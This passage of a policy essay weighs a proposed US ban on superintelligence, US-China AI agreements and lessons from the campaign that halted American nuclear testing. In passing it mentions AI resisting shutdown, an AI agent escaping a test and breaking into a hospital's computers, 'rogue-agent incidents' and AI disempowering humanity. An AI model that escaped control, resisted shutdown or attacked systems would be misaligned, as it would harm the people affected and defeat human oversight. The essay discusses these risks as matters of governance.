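- **A temporary pause.** Companies must stop developing advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.
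- **A new department.** A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- **Penalties.** A person who breaks the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing a nuclear weapon. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing it to dissolve.

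Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system after the pause. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The bill goes far beyond any other measure American advocates have sought. Even the ban that Governor Hochul removed from New York's RAISE Act covered only deployment.

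The definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either would be illegal. One covers AI that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the United States government. The other covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The word "match" matters because superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people, while AI that merely matches them is closer to what companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". On the day of that announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful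 enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the ban covered a product already on the market. The sponsors may want that, but many people who would support a ban on future superintelligence might not.

The bill would also commit the United States to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The American ban would not depend on any of these efforts succeeding. Sanders would thus reverse the order Congress followed with chemical weapons, where the treaty came before the criminal law.

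Anyone who accepts the numbers in the table will object that the bill puts the United States in the worst cell. The sponsors partly answer this with export controls, which make it harder for China to race. A better answer is to reject the numbers. Sanders told the Associated Press that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control". If he is right, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and an American project only adds another chance of disaster to the Chinese one. By this reasoning, an American ban is worthwhile even if China refuses to join, though much less so than a ban that covers both countries.

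Few members of Congress seem to be that worried. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could give it a hearing, but Trump would almost certainly veto it. Its most likely use is to make other proposals, such as mandatory audits or emergency shutdown orders, look moderate.

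### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents held three summits in 2026 at which they reached understandings on AI, and the evidence for these varies.

| Summit | What they agreed on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | The two governments would hold talks | A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson |
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
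| **Shenzhen, November** | Humans should take part in major military decisions | The American Treasury secretary's remarks on television |

The September agreement is the best documented. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman systems that Sanders wants to ban. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement.

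Some people compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. But neither statement stops a company from building such an agent, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

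The November understanding comes closer to a red line, but the only detailed account of it comes from Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who described it in two ways. In a November 20 interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target during a battle, while the second would cover only the order to start a large operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

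Xi had made a similar promise in November 2024, when he and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that statement. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action, but less of it is in writing.

It would also be very hard to verify, because nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer or a computer approved an attack. This may matter less than it would for a pause, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and a country gains little by letting software start a war. The incident channel also helps both countries without requiring much trust. Trump and Xi have so far agreed only on matters where neither would gain much by cheating. They have agreed to nothing on the training of more powerful models, which is what the argument from competition is about and where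 the temptation to cheat is strong.

### Why the letters probably made little difference

The talks were under way before the letters. Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, several days before the senators wrote, and Van Hollen's letter mentioned news reports that Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI. By July the governments were planning a meeting for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

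The senators got none of their own additions, which were a formal agreement, common testing rules, verification and a possible pause. They had also asked for human control over military AI, and Bessent announced something similar two months later. But Biden had already secured a promise of human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, and *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control. Trump and Xi could easily have reached the Shenzhen understanding without the senators' letter.

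Security fears probably had more influence. In May, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors" such as criminals and terrorists, Semafor reported. A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public. The rogue-agent incidents that summer gave both governments a practical reason to want an incident channel, but they came too late to explain the May decision to start talks.

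The presidents' wider interests explain the rest. Both wanted calmer relations, and Xi wanted to prolong a truce in the trade war. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, so an easy agreement on AI gave them something to announce. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. This explanation flatters Beijing, is hard to check, and doesn't fit very well with Bessent's insistence that America remained the "undisputed leader".

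Trump's behavior that week suggests that he objects less to the subject of an international agreement than to a UN body that might supervise the United States. Within days of rejecting global control of AI at the UN, he agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel with Xi. His administration had also voted against the 2025 UN resolution on human control of nuclear weapons, yet in Shenzhen he apparently accepted a broader version of the same principle. An international red line that Trump would sign is therefore more likely to come from a summit with Xi than from the Global Call's campaign at the UN.

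### A letter without Republicans

All 17 senators who signed Van Hollen's letter were Democrats, as were the House members behind the other letters. The 17 made up only a little over a third of the Senate's Democrats and their allies. Some had also attacked Trump's dealings with Xi. In May, Van Hollen and Duckworth joined a statement by Senate Foreign Relations Democrats that called dialogue with China important but said Trump had failed to advance any objective that mattered to Americans. Trump therefore had little reason to see their advice on his next summit as friendly.

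The absence of Republicans hurts the case for a red line more than the small number of signers does. Assurance about China is supposed to win over people who would support limits on AI if they did not fear losing the race, and many of those people should be Republicans. Some Republicans support strict rules at home. Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require federal tests of the most powerful models and fine companies at least $1 million a day if they refused. Hawley proposed these tests without waiting for China to adopt them.

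One reply is that the letters are a poor test. Republicans seldom sign a letter that Democrats write to a Republican president, and this one mentioned a pause, which Trump had just rejected in public. No one has yet offered Congress a limit that China has accepted and inspectors can check, so such an offer might still change some votes. Semafor also found in May that the debate over AI talks with China did not divide neatly along party lines.

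Trump would be the best person to offer China a deal. Even after their gains in November, Senate Democrats will need about a dozen Republicans to approve a treaty. Republicans who would call a Democratic president's deal with Beijing a surrender might support the same deal from Trump. He could also make a less formal agreement without Senate approval. But he would first have to want a deal that limits American companies.

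## Nuclear testing: an earlier campaign that used both routes

In the 1980s, Americans who wanted to stop nuclear testing were told that if the United States stopped, the Soviet Union would carry on in secret and pull ahead. AI safety advocates now hear much the same objection about China. The campaigners worked through referendums, Congress and contacts with Soviet scientists, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. It stopped under an ordinary act of Congress, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty meant to make the halt permanent.

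### The freeze campaign

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 planning to build many new nuclear weapons before negotiating over them. A mass movement demanded instead that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying such weapons. About a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982, to support this "freeze", according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a memoir by three physicists who worked on arms control.

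Supporters also put the freeze on ballots. Wisconsin voted first, in September 1982, and 76 percent voted yes, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reports that more than 11 million Americans voted for a freeze that fall, and that it won in nine of ten states and 34 of 37 local referendums. These votes had no legal force over weapons policy. New Jersey's measure, for example, only required a state official to send the result to the president and Congress.

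In August 1982 the House replaced a freeze resolution with a milder text by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and in May 1983 the House approved a freeze by 278 to 149. By then Reagan's supporters had added a condition that any freeze would end if weapons reductions did not follow within a set time. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called the resolution "largely symbolic" and Senate approval unlikely.

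Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who joined the freeze protests as a student, concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that the campaigners never got the freeze but made Reagan open talks with the Soviets earlier than he had intended. In an earlier statistical analysis, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), Knopf found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War. But once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms.

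### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He had planned a halt of about five months but extended it through 1986. Reagan declined to join and continued American tests, and the Soviets resumed theirs in February 1987.

Opponents of a test ban said nobody could verify it. An underground explosion shakes the ground like a small earthquake, and seismometers can record it from thousands of miles away. In 1979 instruments in Norway picked up a Soviet test in Kazakhstan with the force of only 500 tons of TNT. But opponents argued that the Soviets could set off a bomb in a huge cavern and weaken the signal by a factor of 300, a figure von Hippel and colleagues call exaggerated.

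On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, had obtained his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9.

NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that the finished stations, with instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons. Even if a cavern weakened the signal by a factor of 300, a one-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about three tons, which the stations might still have detected. They would have been less useful for detecting a secret test elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

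At first the scientists had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because of the moratorium. The project's value was mainly political. Americans had long complained that the Soviet Union would never accept inspectors, but it had now let foreigners install monitoring equipment near one of its most secret sites. The Reagan administration, by contrast, would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device that the administration preferred.

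On August 8, 1986, the House voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviets also refrained. NRDC reported that its project had helped persuade moderates such as Representative Les Aspin, and that the House had never before adopted a binding moratorium. But the House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

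NRDC had an interest in claiming credit, and the House had already passed a nonbinding resolution favoring test ban talks that February, before the agreement on the stations. The project probably mattered most to members who liked the idea of a ban but doubted that the Soviets would let anyone verify compliance.

### Protest in Kazakhstan and the second Soviet halt

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at its Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan between 1949 and 1989, according to NTI's *Semipalatinsk Test Site*. Nearby residents could not safely object until Gorbachev relaxed political controls. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov was due to read his poems on television, but he used the broadcast to call for a protest meeting instead.

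The movement that followed called itself Nevada-Semipalatinsk, in solidarity with opponents of testing in the United States. It collected more than a million signatures, and Soviet officials canceled most of the tests they had planned for that year. The last test at Semipalatinsk took place in October 1989. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991.

That October, Gorbachev announced a new one-year halt to all Soviet tests. Russian President Boris Yeltsin continued it after the Soviet Union broke up in December, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. American campaigners thus benefited from a protest they had encouraged but not led. The Kazakhs were protesting about their own health and land, and their republic was gaining power as Moscow weakened.

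### The amendment of 1992

On June 4, 1992, the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to American tests. The halt would end early if the president certified that Russia or another former Soviet republic had tested. Republican senator Mark Hatfield and Democratic senators James Exon and George Mitchell, the majority leader, proposed a nine-month halt followed by an eventual ban. The Senate passed their proposal on August 3 by 68 votes to 26. Seventeen Republicans and 51 Democrats voted for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*.

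Section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) contains the final terms of the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment.

| Period | What the United States could test |
|---|---|
| **October 1992 to June 1993** | Nothing |
| **July 1993 to September 1996** | At most 15 weapons, mainly to check new safety features, and only after the president had reported his plans and Congress had had 90 days to block them |
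| **After September 30, 1996** | Nothing, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date" |

The law also required the president to plan for an international ban on all nuclear tests by the end of September 1996. Congress enforced the limits by forbidding the government to spend money on any test that broke them.

President George H. W. Bush opposed the amendment and had threatened a veto. The House's June vote had fallen well short of the two-thirds needed to override one. But the sponsors had put the amendment into a $22 billion spending bill for energy and water projects, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state. Bush was running for reelection, and he signed the bill on October 2.

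In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) praised the accelerator and the jobs it would create, but called the testing section "highly objectionable" and complained that it made American testing "dependent on actions by another country". The section was part of a spending bill, and House Republicans used the same tactic in 2025 when they put their moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The tactic worked in 1992 because a large Senate majority supported the amendment itself.

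### A rejected treaty and a ban that lapsed

President Bill Clinton conducted none of the 15 permitted tests, though after China tested a weapon in October 1993, he ordered the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests the next year. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and Clinton signed it that September.

The Senate rejected the treaty on October 13, 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 51 voted against, and one voted "present", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The treaty needed 67 votes to pass. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests and that the United States might need to test its aging warheads.

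In 1992, 68 senators had voted to end American testing by statute. Republicans had since taken control of the Senate, which explains much of the difference. The treaty also required a greater commitment from doubtful senators. A later Congress could repeal the 1992 law, and its ban would end automatically if a foreign country tested. A senator who wanted to stop testing for now could support that law without promising other governments that the United States would never test again.

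India and Pakistan had already triggered that automatic exception before the treaty vote by testing nuclear weapons in May 1998. Congress had mainly worried about a different country, but the law's wording covers any foreign state. On a plain reading, the legal ban ended that month, and each president since then has chosen to continue the halt. If a law banning a dangerous kind of AI had a similarly broad exception, one laboratory in a country that few legislators had thought about could cause the ban to lapse.

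The halt has lasted anyway, partly because the weapons laboratories can instead check warheads with computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 such experiments by August 2025.

In the fall of 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons again, citing other countries' programs. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the tests would involve "non-critical explosions", as *Donald Trump's Nuclear Weapons Testing Restart Could Provoke China, Russia* (2025) reports. As of early December 2026, the United States does not seem to have carried out a nuclear explosion.

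The treaty has 188 signatures but is not in force, because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which has withdrawn its earlier ratification. Its monitoring network operates, but nobody can yet demand the on-site inspections that the treaty would allow. The lack of inspections matters in a current dispute, in which the United States accused China in 2026 of a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies testing, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive. On September 30, 2026, the agency that maintains American warheads set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026).

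### Why American testing stopped

One explanation attributes the halt in testing mainly to the end of the Cold War and gives campaigners little credit. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1992 that the end of Communist rule in Moscow and cuts in both arsenals had "set the stage" for the Senate's vote. PBS's *Trump's remarks on nuclear testing upend decades of U.S. policy* also puts the Soviet collapse first among the reasons for the halt. The timing fits this explanation, because the House had regularly approved limits on testing, but supporters had never had a Senate majority until the Soviet Union was gone.

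The Bush administration still wanted to conduct a modest number of tests after the Cold War ended, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the amendment "irresponsible". China also kept testing until 1996. The Soviet collapse made a halt much less frightening to senators, but somebody still had to propose one and attach it to a bill the president would sign. Advocates had spent a decade bringing the idea to Congress, and the House had already passed a binding version in 1986. This fits Knopf's view that activists have the most influence over which proposals get attention. Congress also wrote the terms itself in 1992, so advocates could avoid the closed negotiations in which Knopf found them weak.

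In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, looked for the activists' influence on the Soviet side, using Russian archives and interviews with activists and officials. He concluded that contacts across borders were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and encouraged moderate responses. If he is right, the end of the Cold War and activism are not fully separate explanations, since activists influenced some of the Soviet decisions that eased the rivalry.

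The seismic project was an unusual boomerang. American scientists who could not persuade their own president turned to the Soviet government, which helped mainly by opening a test site rather than by pressuring Washington. That access gave members of Congress a new response to the objection that a test ban could not be verified.

In 1992 other countries contributed to the campaign by pausing their own tests. Mitchell told the Senate that an American halt would be a fitting response to the Russian and French moratoriums and would help Yeltsin against his own military. Of the four things an international red line might add, these pauses were closest to assurance about rivals, and they came without a treaty. The amendment would probably have failed if Russia had still been testing, since even the House's one-year halt depended on Russian restraint. But foreign restraint was not enough by itself,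 since neither Reagan nor the Senate had responded when Gorbachev offered it in 1985.

Congress stopped American nuclear tests before any treaty existed and directed the executive to seek one. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, says in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022) that the law set a precedent that "prompted other countries to stop testing". That is true of Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada and had no other site ready. It is doubtful for Russia and France, which had paused testing before the United States did. France also resumed testing in 1995 before stopping for good the next year.

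### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear explosion sends a signal around the world, even if the government responsible wants to keep it secret. American senators in 1992 could therefore be fairly confident that they would hear about any Russian test large enough to matter. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Although a large data center is hard to hide, its operator can conceal what the chips are doing without much difficulty.

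Even with seismometers on every continent, governments still argue about the smallest tests, such as the alleged one at Lop Nur. Cases that are hard to verify could be much more common for AI. Many proposed red lines concern what a model can do, such as copying itself, and two models that use the same amount of computing can differ completely in such abilities. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so violations could become harder to spot every year.

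Inspectors would therefore need access inside data centers from the beginning, whereas the 1992 law relied on detection from a distance. The NRDC project suggests that American and Chinese researchers could start by trying out a monitoring method at one willing data center in each country, before their governments agreed on any limit. Von Hippel and colleagues say they learned that governments give far more attention to demonstrations and visits than to papers. But the seismologists in Kazakhstan could measure an explosion without learning how the bomb worked, while a monitor inside a data center might expose a company's secrets.

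The other large difference is that the American government owned its nuclear weapons and paid for every test, so Congress could stop testing by refusing to fund it. Frontier AI developers spend mostly private money, so to stop them Congress would have to regulate private companies, which could challenge the law in court. The companies can also fund super PACs to defeat the legislators who voted for it, which a government weapons laboratory could not do.

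AI companies would also lose more from a halt than the United States lost by ending nuclear tests. By 1992 the country had carried out more than a thousand tests, and it kept the weapons they had proved. The halt protected its lead, because other countries had less test data. An AI company that stopped training new models could keep selling its old ones, but customers would leave as soon as a competitor released something better. Simulations can't replace the next model the way subcritical experiments replaced nuclear tests.

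AI safety advocates have one advantage over the freeze campaigners because AI companies are privately owned. California can regulate an AI company directly, unless Congress or a court stops it. Wisconsin had no power over the federal government's weapons, so the three-quarters of its voters who supported a freeze could only ask Washington to negotiate one.
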